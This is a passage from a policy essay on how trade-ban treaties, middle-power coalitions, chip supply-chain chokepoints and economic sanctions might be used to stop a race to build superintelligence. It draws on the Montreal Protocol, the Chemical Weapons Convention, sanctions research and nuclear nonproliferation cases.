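It is harder to say how much of this was due to the trade ban. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* emphasises that the market open to outsiders shrank with each new member, until joining was almost unavoidable. But Barrett also lists other reasons joining was attractive. CFCs did serious damage, mainly through skin cancer, and replacing them cost fairly little. The companies that made them were best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market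 in place of the one it closed.

Joining may have saved money for the rich countries that founded the treaty. If so, they would have acted without any trade threat, and cheap substitutes better explain their membership. Poorer countries had less reason to join. India was planning to expand its production of CFCs and resisted at first. In 1990 the parties set up a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries cover poorer countries' compliance costs. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. China and India joined after the parties created the fund, so we can't easily separate the effect of the money from that of the trade threat.

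South Korea is more informative, because it joined in 1992 without drawing on the fund. Duncan Brack, in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996), cites it as a country swayed by the trade rules. Barrett and Dannenberg cite statistical evidence from a 2015 study by Ulrich Wagner, who found that, because of the trade restriction, early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt. Substitutes probably produced the founding group, and the trade ban and the fund probably then brought in the rest.

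An AI treaty could copy the ban and the fund, but it would have trouble attracting founding members the way Montreal did. A limit on superintelligence gives AI companies no replacement product to sell. The limit would also be hard to enforce at a border. Montreal's negotiators considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, and experts concluded that this was not feasible. Customs officers would find it at least as hard to tell whether a forbidden AI system had helped to design a car or write a program.

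### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in April 1997, also limits trade with countries that have not joined. It sorts chemicals into three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Parties may not transfer Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents, to non-parties. Since April 2000, the convention has also banned trade with non-parties in Schedule 2 chemicals, which include weapons ingredients with some civilian uses. Parties may still export Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, to non-parties if the buyer's government certifies that the use is peaceful.

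The trade rules gave American companies a reason to support the treaty. The chemical industry's main association warned that staying out could cost the industry up to $600 million a year in exports, and the Senate approved ratification by 74 votes to 26, five days before the treaty took effect. The threatened loss helped to bring the United States in, but it was only roughly 1 per cent of the industry's exports, and the country had little to give up because it had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons.

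The Chemical Weapons Convention's restrictions on trade with non-members have not persuaded countries with a strong security motive to join. The convention has 193 parties, but Egypt, Israel and North Korea are still outside. Egypt links its membership to Israel's nuclear weapons, and a shortage of Schedule 2 chemicals does not change that. Syria joined only in 2013, under threat of American air strikes.

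### A treaty that starts with middle powers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* applies the same logic to AI. It proposes a binding agreement that could begin without the United States or China and grow until they joined. Its members would use several kinds of pressure:

- **Trade restrictions:** members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.
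- **Rising penalties:** as an outsider moved towards more dangerous research, members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation.
- **Joint action:** the treaty would tie each penalty to a red line announced in advance. All members would act at once, so that the target could not single out one of them for retaliation.
- **Self-defence:** in extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent attack.

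An outsider could end the pressure by accepting a verification system that checks whether anyone is building superintelligence.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, governments could announce their support without taking on the full burden of membership or immediately provoking a superpower. The table below shows how several groups compare with both thresholds. It uses rounded International Monetary Fund estimates of 2025 GDP at market exchange rates and United Nations population figures.

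| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (EU) | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| India, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Mexico | 9% | 28% | No |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria, Mexico and the Philippines | 36% | 21% | Yes |

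Rich democracies easily have enough GDP to start the agreement, but not enough people. India's membership alone would make up the shortfall. Without India, they would need about five other large countries, each of which could ask for concessions. The EU and India could start the agreement as a pair, but only narrowly. If Italy stayed out, their share of world GDP would fall to about 19 per cent, which is too little to start it.

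By Barrett's model, 20 per cent is a low starting point, equivalent to two members in the ten-state example, where joining is worthwhile only after seven have joined. An undecided government would also have to consider how the superpowers might respond. The United States and China together have about 43 per cent of world GDP, so losing access to both markets would hurt far more than losing access to the EU and India. If we use GDP as a rough measure of a market's value, the coalition would need about three quarters of the rest of the world's economy to outweigh both superpowers, and a little under half to outweigh the United States alone.

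The proposal would start with mild measures and let the pressure grow as more states join. Suppose that restricting only AI goods cuts the loss per partner from 1 to 0.1. Two founders would then lose 0.8 each in trade. A state with a joining cost of 4 would never join, because even complete exclusion would cost it only 0.9, but a state with a joining cost of 0.4 would join once seven others had. Middle powers with no chance of winning the race may well have joining costs that low. Mild measures could therefore help the coalition recruit other middle powers, but would not induce the United States or China to join. That would require the harsher penalties, which also cost the members more.

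The coalition might not have to outweigh both superpowers for long, since each could badly hurt the other by joining. If China joined the EU, India and the other five rich democracies in the table, the group would have about half of world GDP, against 26 per cent for the United States. If the United States joined instead, the group would have about 60 per cent, against 17 per cent for China. China might have more to gain from going first, because members could buy chips that China now struggles to get. But that prospect would give Washington a strong reason to break up the coalition before it grew.

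### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start at the other end. The four work at MIRI, and their draft puts the United States and China in charge from the first day. Its main rules are:

- **Training:** nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, required. Runs above 10²² need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
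- **Chips:** within 120 days, members must place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could reach the lower training limit in about a week, but would need two years to reach the upper one.
- **Research:** members must ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given ability by about two thirds each year, so a cap on training alone would gradually lose its effect.
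- **Trade:** members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse them to everyone else. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the agreement of both Washington and Beijing, even between members, because a country could join, build factories and then leave.

At first, non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet. The coalition could later stop that too, and cut off their access to AI models. MIRI also suggests banning imports of AI services from non-members, which might otherwise undercut more careful companies. To encourage countries to join, the coalition would offer access to its computing for beneficial uses, plus technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries, similar to the Montreal Protocol's fund. Before leaving, a member would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters.

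Taiwan makes most of the chips, but China would not accept it as a state party. Scher and colleagues point to an existing workaround. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States.

With both leading countries inside, the trade measures would probably work on most others. The coalition would begin with more than two fifths of the world economy and the two largest AI industries, and few governments would give up access to both in order to build a frontier model alone. But these measures do nothing to bring the two leading countries together. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They expect that to change if their political leaders come to understand the danger, so the plan still depends on persuasion.

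The draft also gives the two founders an advantage over everyone else. They are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which takes active decisions by consensus. A challenge inspection, meaning a visit to a suspected secret site, needs the council's approval, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Monitoring of declared sites and each side's own spying would continue, but inspectors would be most useful at hidden sites. Other governments might object to rules that the United States and China could tighten for everyone yet avoid following. Barrett warns that using blunt trade restrictions to enforce an unfair agreement may simply start a trade war.

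The two proposals are compatible. The middle powers could adopt MIRI's verification rules in their agreement and pressure outsiders to accept them. Most of the agreement's terms would then come from MIRI's draft.

### Who controls the chips

Middle powers have more influence over AI hardware than their share of the world economy suggests. Scher and colleagues describe how few companies make the essential parts, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes the materials and equipment that Japan and Europe supply.

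| Link in the chain | Main suppliers | Likely effect of a cutoff | What the supplier's country risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker | Slows new factories over years, and existing ones sooner if ASML also withholds parts and repairs | Lost sales, and American parts that ASML needs |
| Making advanced processors | TSMC of Taiwan, with about 90% of the market | Cuts the supply of new AI chips within months | American military support against China |
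| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States | Leaves too little memory for new AI chips | A major export industry and the American alliance |
| Wafers and specialised chemicals | Several Japanese companies | Halts production once stocks run out | The American alliance and access to Nvidia chips |

The Netherlands would be the natural place to start, because it belongs to the EU and ASML has no rival. But a ban on selling new ASML machines would leave existing factories running for years. Taiwan could stop new chips fastest but is the least likely to try, because North American customers provide most of TSMC's revenue and the island depends on American weapons for its defence. South Korea and Japan could also do serious damage, but both host American troops and rely on American protection from nuclear-armed neighbours.

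A cutoff would also affect the United States more than China. China already cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, and US-led controls limit its access to the best chips and memory. Middle powers therefore have much less left to withhold from China than from the United States. China is also building its own supply chain, though slowly. A coalition that treated both countries the same would mainly slow the American projects.

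That might help in one respect, because in the two-state model a follower is more willing to pause when it is closer to the leader. But American officials would be more likely to see it as helping China win. A coalition would need to answer that charge, perhaps by threatening to withhold servicing and materials from Chinese factories as well.

Nobody knows how well such threats would work. *Challenges to Chokepoints* notes that researchers have not tested whether middle powers can use control of a supply chain to gain influence. It looks at talks between the United States and the Netherlands in 2022–24 over sales of ASML's older machines to China. The Dutch controlled the technology, but Washington largely got the restrictions it wanted, which shows that such control can attract pressure as well as provide leverage.

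Brookings advises middle powers not to use these positions as pressure, because doing so would invite a confrontation. It would rather both sides hold back because they need each other. This advice is sensible for governments that want to keep their independence in a world with very powerful AI, but it is less useful to a government that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, since mutual restraint over trade would not stop the race to build it.

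### Keeping the members together

A superpower can break up a coalition by persuading a few members to leave. Suppose eight states have joined in the ten-state example. Each member pays 4 to belong and loses two partners at a cost of 1 each, for a total of 6, whereas leaving would cost it 7. An outsider could therefore buy off one member for a little more than 1. The remaining seven would then each pay 7 to stay but only 6 to leave, so the treaty would collapse. If all ten states had joined, buying off one member would take more than 5. A coalition is most fragile just after it passes the tipping point, so a superpower that wants to break it up has good reason to act early.

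The United States can make such an offer, or the equivalent threat, in many ways. Brookings expects that even a cautious effort at independence could lead Washington to attach conditions to chip licences and cloud contracts, threaten semiconductor tariffs or use its security ties as leverage. Access can also disappear quickly. In June 2026 a US export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the order.

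Many of the countries that a coalition would need have joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter saying that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a rival Chinese organisation, and it is unclear whether anyone sent the letter. But its wording would also cover a treaty that cut off American companies.

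Attempts to reduce this dependence have not got far. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and factories, plans to run them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven very large AI computing centres, backed by up to €10 billion of public money. By comparison, five American companies may spend over $700 billion in 2026 alone. Governments could stockpile chips and arrange to run their most important services on openly available models, which would let them survive a cutoff for a while.

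The middle-power proposal's main defence is joint action, since a superpower that retaliated would have to take on every member at once. Joint action works well against tariffs, which members can answer together, but poorly against a private warning to one government about its air defences. One of the proposal's designers has conceded that the first version did not deal with this problem, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. In the ten-state example, an extra penalty of 3 for leaving would raise the inducement needed to make one of eight members leave from about 1 to about 4. The penalty would also make governments more hesitant to sign.

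The designer's stronger reply is that the coalition would need governments deeply convinced of the danger. If leaders think that even the best outcome of a superintelligence race is American control over their country, the United States has little to offer them. This seems right, so the trade measures cannot replace persuasion, because someone has to convince the founding governments before they can put pressure on anyone else.

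Forethought, a research organisation, draws the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. Because the United States needs middle powers to beat China, it advises them to help the United States win in return for a share of the benefits. A government would find it hard to use the same lithography machines as leverage for both this bargain and the treaty. Forethought's plan is much easier to start, because one country can negotiate it alone, but it gives middle powers no way to stop a dangerous project.

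### Retaliation from China

China could retaliate as well. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network, describes Chinese export controls as a system built mainly for deterrence and coercion in economic conflicts. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of cheap, simple chips, and China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants. Carmakers in several countries ran short. Although the chips were far from the frontier of AI, the shortage was enough to make the Dutch government suspend its order within two months.

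Broad controls also tend to weaken with time. During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated restrictions on exports to communist states through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that the restrictions kept expanding, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. The middle-power proposal would start with comprehensive controls and broaden them in later stages. Controls on a short list of items that are hard to replace, such as lithography machines and advanced memory, would probably hold up better.

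Basing the rules on what a state does would help. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, warns that controls aimed at particular countries undermine the legitimacy of export controls in general, because the established systems rest on shared security reasons that apply to everyone. The proposal's red lines meet that standard, since they would be the same for any country. Its basic trade restrictions meet it less well, because they would also affect outsiders that are doing nothing dangerous.

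### Whether there is enough time

The proposal's designers accept that it depends heavily on starting early. While superintelligence seems distant, a superpower might give up pursuing it to protect its trade. Once its leaders believe they are close to building it, they may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. In the model, the cost of joining then rises until no loss of trade can match it.

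The Montreal Protocol took 25 months from the start of formal talks to entry into force, when cheap substitutes were available and the largest producers took part. If governments began talks on an AI treaty in January 2027 and kept to that pace, the treaty would bind its first members in February 2029. By then, the two-year period within which Anthropic warned that AI might learn to build its own successors would be over. Even then, a cutoff would stop only new chips, and data centres already running could continue for years.

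One of the designers replies that severe economic measures might still slow the leading projects, giving middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. The coalition could also save time by agreeing in advance on the list of goods, the red lines and the first penalties. Then, if an accident or a sudden jump in capabilities frightened enough governments at once, they would only need to sign.

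## Economic coercion: sanctions, alliance threats and chip controls

Economic coercion usually targets one state and one policy, whereas a treaty's trade measures apply to every state that stays outside the treaty. The state making the threat, called the sender, can block trade, freeze assets, cut off aid or refuse to export a technology. If the target is an ally, the sender can also threaten to stop defending it. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, so it has an obvious tool for this kind of pressure.

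### When a target gives in

Suppose the sender demands something that the target values at D, and the penalty for refusing would cost the target L. The target thinks the chance of suffering the penalty is p if it refuses. It also sees some chance, q, of suffering the penalty even if it complies. Refusing therefore costs pL and complying costs D + qL, so the target does better by complying when

D < (p − q) × L

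L depends on how much the target relies on the sender and how easily it can find other suppliers. The sender's own losses lower p, because a government whose companies are losing sales may not carry out its threat. D is small if the sender wants a few prisoners released, and very large if complying would leave the target open to attack.

People tend to forget q. Let D = 5, L = 10 and p = 0.8. If q is 0.1, the right side is 7 and the target complies. If q is 0.4, the right side is 4 and the target refuses, although the penalty for refusing is as harsh and as likely as before. A sender therefore has to convince the target both that it will impose the penalty if the target refuses and that it will lift the penalty if the target complies.

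### How often sanctions succeed

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the first large set of cases. Their 1990 edition covered 115 uses of sanctions from 1914 to 1990. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on both how far the sender got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a result of 9 or more as a success. If a sender got everything it wanted (4) but the sanctions contributed little (2), the case scored 8 and counted as a failure. They found 40 successes, about 34 per cent of the cases.

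Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, went through those 40 cases and accepted five. He sorted the others as follows:

- In 18 cases, force or the threat of force decided the outcome. Rhodesia's white minority government, for example, withstood sanctions for ten years and sought terms only when guerrillas began to win.
- In eight, the target made no meaningful concession.
- Six were commercial disputes, mostly over compensation for seized property.
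- In three, the evidence did not settle what the sanctions had achieved.

Pape also removed 30 of the 115 cases because they were duplicates, trade disputes, embargoes or part of a war. That left five successes in 85 cases, or 6 per cent. Three of the five were over trivial matters, such as Canada's decision not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem.

The two counts differ so much largely because the researchers asked different questions. Pape asked what sanctions can achieve by themselves, so he credited them only when he found no better explanation. If a target gave in soon after a military threat, he normally credited the threat. That is reasonable for his question, but it gives sanctions no credit for making a target easier to defeat. Hufbauer and his co-authors asked whether sanctions made a significant contribution. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues,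 2007) later extended their study to 174 cases. In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Hufbauer claims success in a third of 224 episodes and admits to using "tolerant standards". Elliott defended the original count, and Pape stood by his own in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

These researchers mostly studied sanctions that governments had imposed. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005*, also included threats. They searched news archives, wrote a summary of each case and had coders classify it. They found 1,412 cases, including 567 in which the sender threatened sanctions but never imposed them. The target gave in or negotiated a settlement in 576 cases, and 262 of those (45 per cent) ended before the sender imposed sanctions.

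| Count | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott (1990) | 115 | The sender largely got its way and sanctions helped | 34% |
| Pape | 85 | The target conceded and nothing else explains it better | 6% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1,412 | The target gave in, at least partly | 27% |
| Morgan and colleagues, broad | 1,412 | The target gave in or negotiated a settlement | 41% |

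The last two rates rise to 38 and 56 per cent if we leave out cases with no known outcome.

These data may make threats look more effective than they are. The 262 early successes are 46 per cent of the cases that stopped at a threat, but that group leaves out failed threats that the sender carried out, which are counted as imposed sanctions. If every imposed sanction had followed a threat, threats would have succeeded in only 19 per cent of cases. The true rate is between these two figures.

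Nearly half of the 1,412 cases were also pure trade disputes, in which the target only had to compare sums of money. A demand to stop developing frontier AI would be much closer to the security disputes Pape studied. An earlier section estimated that a government which values a safe win at $10 trillion might need to face a loss of about $700 billion before it stopped racing past a paused rival. If that government puts p at 0.8 and q at 0.3, the threatened loss has to be $1.4 trillion, roughly 7 per cent of China's annual output. At most four of Pape's 85 cases cost the target that large a share of its economy, and all four targets had small economies.

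Bigger penalties do not reliably help either, at least once the sender has imposed them. Pape found no significant link between the damage to the target's economy and the chance that sanctions succeed. Iraq lost 48 per cent of its output for more than five years and still held out. By contrast, *Replication Data for: Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* found that threats work much better when the sanctions would cost the target more. Both findings can be right, because the governments that care most about the loss tend to back down before the sender imposes sanctions.

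Morgan and colleagues found that sanctions imposed by several states succeeded in 51 per cent of cases, against 31 per cent for those imposed by one state alone. Joint sanctions leave the target with fewer other countries to trade with. But governments may also find it easier to recruit partners for demands that the target was likely to accept anyway.

### Nuclear programmes that never started

In the mid-1970s Congress began passing laws that required penalties, such as an end to American aid, for countries that acquired sensitive nuclear technology outside international safeguards. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that these laws made the threat of sanctions believable. Leaders who relied on American trade, aid or troops could see that they might lose them if they started a bomb programme, so they did not start one. The regimes that went ahead were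 insulated from American pressure, and sanctions rarely stopped them.

Because of this selection effect, sanctions look much less effective than they were. Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, found that sanctions ended only three of 22 nuclear programmes that were already under way. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) discusses why South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes when most states did not. Both had started before the sanctions laws existed, so they had not expected to be sanctioned.

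In early 1976, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium after Washington warned that the deal put American loans and the wider security relationship at risk. Pape counts this as a success, with some doubt about the cause. Taiwan promised in 1976 to give up similar work but carried on, so Pape counts that case as a failure. In 1988, after a Taiwanese scientist gave the CIA details of the programme, the United States made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved. A study that ends in 1980 could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about Taiwan from one that ends in 1990.

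Countries that never started a nuclear weapons program may have had reasons other than the threat of sanctions. The main nuclear exporters agreed to restrict sales at about the same time as Congress passed its sanctions laws, and most countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Miller found a similar pattern after allowing for treaty membership, which supports his case, but the effect of the exporters' restrictions is harder to separate from that of the threat of sanctions.

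Miller also argues that rewards work less well than penalties. Andrew Coe, one of his reviewers, disagrees. He says France and Pakistan ignored American offers because both expected the benefits whether or not they stopped. The subtraction in the formula above applies here too, so a reward can change a government's mind only to the extent that complying makes the reward more likely.

If Miller is right, economic threats over AI should work best on countries that have not yet begun a frontier project and that depend heavily on American chips and cloud services. Congress could copy the 1970s laws by setting an automatic penalty for any government that permits training above a fixed limit. Such a law might deter a middle power, but it would probably be less effective against China, which has already invested heavily in frontier AI and so is closer to the 22 cases than to the countries that never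 started.

### Threatening to abandon an ally

American protection did not by itself keep allies from wanting nuclear weapons. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, reports that 12 of 27 countries under American protection explored or pursued the bomb during the Cold War. An ally can never be sure that its protector will still defend it in 20 years. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, concludes from West Germany's behaviour between 1954 and 1969 that the protector may also have to threaten to withdraw its protection. The threat has to come with a promise to continue that protection if the ally complies, and both work better the more the ally needs it.

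West Germany badly needed American military protection. It faced the Soviet army across its border, and hundreds of thousands of American troops were stationed in the country. Its leaders still wanted nuclear weapons, and backed away only after the United States combined pressure with assurances. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969.

Miller finds this account convincing but asks what reassured the Germans. When President Johnson dropped a plan for a nuclear force that NATO members would run jointly, the West German government became interested in nuclear weapons again. Troops and regular consultation were evidently not enough, and American officials would have had trouble knowing in advance what would be enough.

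Washington could similarly threaten to stop defending Japan, South Korea or Britain unless they accepted limits on AI, but it would first have to want those limits itself. The threat is also risky for the United States, because leaving an ally undefended would help a common rival. An ally that believed the threat but doubted that the United States would protect it if it complied might decide that it needed powerful AI of its own.

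### How two rivals enforced the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It allowed the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them. All other parties promised not to acquire any, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise by the five to negotiate towards disarmament.

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked because the United States and the Soviet Union enforced it together. If Washington had let its allies build nuclear weapons, Moscow would have let its own allies do the same. President Kennedy worried, for example, that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help. Neither superpower would have gained much advantage over the other, and both would have lost influence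 over allies that could now defend themselves, so each restrained its own side. This was feasible only because most countries complied willingly, which left few to coerce.

Miller instead thinks American policy hardened because China's nuclear test in 1964 and India's in 1974 made officials fear that one new nuclear power would lead to another. Coe replies that the United States went on to stop most other countries even after six had the bomb, so that effect cannot have been so strong. The disagreement matters for AI because Miller's account implies that a frightened superpower can do a great deal alone, while Coe and Vaynman's implies that it needs its rival's help.

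The United States and China could make a bargain over superintelligence like the one the United States and the Soviet Union made over nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and MIRI's draft treaty would have them police other countries together. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop the American and Soviet arms race. Their combined stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it exceeded 60,000 warheads. An AI treaty on the same model would restrict other countries but leave the United States and China, the two most likely to build superintelligence, free to continue.

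It would also be harder to enforce on third countries. Enriching uranium takes a large plant and rare equipment, whereas a government that wanted its own frontier AI project could start from the weights that Chinese companies publish for some of their best models.

### Libya, Iran and North Korea

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It had made a smaller concession in 1999, after seven years of UN sanctions, when it handed over two men suspected of bombing Pan Am flight 103. Pape had suggested in 1997 that an oil boycott could plausibly win that concession. Libya then wanted foreign investment in its oil industry, and the nuclear programme it offered to trade was not close to producing a bomb.

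Libya approached Britain and the United States about a deal in March 2003, just as the invasion of Iraq began, so fear of being invaded may have contributed to its decision. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), put more weight on how the two governments combined pressure with secret talks, limited demands and concessions in return. Sanctions and air strikes under President Reagan had largely failed. The United States lifted most of its sanctions during 2004.

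Iran had far more to give up. From 2012 the European Union stopped buying its oil, and American sanctions cut it off from much of the world's banking system. Its oil exports fell by more than half. But Iran accepted limits only after the United States dropped its demand for an end to all uranium enrichment. Under the deal of July 2015, Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent, far below weapons grade, and keep up to 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. The time it would need to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

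Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. President Trump left the deal anyway in May 2018, restored the sanctions, and demanded that Iran also stop enriching uranium altogether, limit its missiles and stop supporting armed groups abroad. Iran's oil exports fell further than before, but this time Iran responded by breaking the deal's limits. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

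This is the most useful comparison of the three, because the target was the same and the economic harm was similar. In the formula, L hardly changed, but D had become much larger, and after 2018 Iran had good reason to expect that complying would not prevent sanctions.

North Korea froze its plutonium programme in 1994 in return for fuel oil, two civilian reactors and a promise of better relations. Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), an essay for the Washington think tank CNAS, says that the United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits and that North Korea started a secret enrichment programme afterwards. Other accounts date North Korea's first dealings with Pakistani enrichment experts to the 1990s, so both sides may have been hedging from early on. The deal broke down in 2002, ending the freeze, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

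Much harsher sanctions followed, especially in 2016 and 2017, but North Korea kept its weapons. It had almost no trade with the United States to lose, and China, which accounted for most of its trade, never pressed it to the point of collapse. Millar, Lopez and colleagues (2020) note in *From Crisis to Opportunity* that American policy had some limited success when it included economic and political incentives.

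| Target | What it stood to lose | What it got for complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1960s | American protection | Continued protection | Gave up the idea of a bomb |
| South Korea, 1975–76 | American protection and loans | Continued alliance | Cancelled the plutonium plant |
| Libya, 2003 | Oil investment | Sanctions lifted from 2004 | Gave up its programme |
| Iran, 2012–15 | Oil sales and banking | Sanctions lifted in 2016 | Accepted limits |
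| Iran, from 2018 | Oil sales and banking | Little reason to expect lasting relief | Broke the limits |
| North Korea, from 2006 | Little direct American trade | Brief talks and offers | Kept its weapons |

The countries that gave in to pressure over their nuclear programs depended on the country pressuring them, had not yet built a bomb and expected to be better off with a deal. South Africa did dismantle six finished bombs around 1990, but its government was about to hand over power and its main security threat was fading.

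American promises have also become less credible. Iraq had dismantled its weapons programmes, but sanctions stayed in place and the United States invaded in 2003. In 2011 American aircraft took part in the NATO campaign that helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials said at the time that Libya had been tricked into disarming. CNAS concludes that nuclear sanctions will become harder for Washington to use the longer it punishes countries that have complied. Chinese officials considering an offer on AI could doubt American promises for the same reason.

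### American chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just within the original limits. Many later controls have closed similar gaps.

Pape would class the chip controls as a strategic embargo rather than economic sanctions. An embargo withholds particular goods to slow a rival's military progress, whereas a sender imposes sanctions to make the target change its mind and will lift them if it does. The success rates above are therefore little help in judging whether the chip controls work as their designers intended, which depends on how much they have delayed China.

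Chip controls have clearly hindered Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies got around the controls mainly by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China and by smuggling. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

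A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that rents significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. That estimate comes from unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), and Moonshot has some reason to exaggerate the harm.

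Four years of chip controls have not opened a wide gap between American and Chinese models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public American models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months for cybersecurity. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap is probably larger. We also don't know how close China would be without the controls. A developer that is three months behind despite a shortage of chips might have caught up without that shortage.

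### What China can withhold

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and other products. In April 2025, it responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for several days. SIPRI says China has learned a great deal about which foreign companies depend on its products, so it can target its next restrictions better. China has also used the same tool against Japan over remarks about Taiwan.

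This pressure led to concessions on both sides. In the summer of 2025 the United States lifted new restrictions on chip-design software and again allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a less powerful version of its AI chips, while China resumed rare-earth exports. In October China announced much broader export controls, and Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. On 30 October the two governments agreed to suspend several of their newest measures for a year.

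Each country can therefore damage the other quickly, and neither can be confident of winning. In the formula, harm to the sender lowers p. If Chinese officials expect an American president to retreat once car factories close, a threat of tighter chip controls will not worry them much. Chinese threats will not worry American officials much either, because the United States and its allies are building their own rare-earth mines and refineries, although this will take years.

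### Chips for minerals, but not for AI limits

Neither government has announced an offer to relax chip controls in return for limits on AI, though the United States has relaxed them in return for other things. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the H20 decision a "negotiating chip" in the 2025 trade talks. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. SIPRI contrasts this with the Biden administration, which kept the controls focused on national security.

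The timing in November 2026 also suggests that the controls were not being offered in a trade. The rule on remote access took effect on the day Trump spoke in Shenzhen about "joint guardrails", although he could have held it back as something to offer. On 3 December Congress was considering even stricter controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). A law would make the controls harder to bargain with, because a president could no longer promise to lift them.

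Amodei and others who want both a slowdown and strict chip controls see the controls mainly as a way to keep the American lead. This position is coherent, but it means Beijing would accept a limit on AI without getting chips in return.

### A bargaining chip, or a reason to race

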